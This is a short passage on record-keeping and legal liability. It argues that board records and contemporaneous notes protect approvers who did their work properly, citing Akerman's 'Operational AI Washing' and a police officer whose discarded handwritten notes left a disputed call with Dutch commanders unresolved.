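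Companies sometimes worry that such records will help whoever sues them. Akerman's *Operational AI Washing* describes board records as both the plaintiff's main weapon and "the company's primary shield". A record that shows a manager ignoring a known error would certainly help the plaintiff, but an approver who did the work properly has little other proof of it. The police officer who spoke to the Dutch commanders on 1 October took notes by hand, turned them into an email and threw the originals away. When the Dutch disputed the force's account, the inspectors could not establish what had been said on the call. If the notes matched the email, they would have been the best evidence in the officer's defence.
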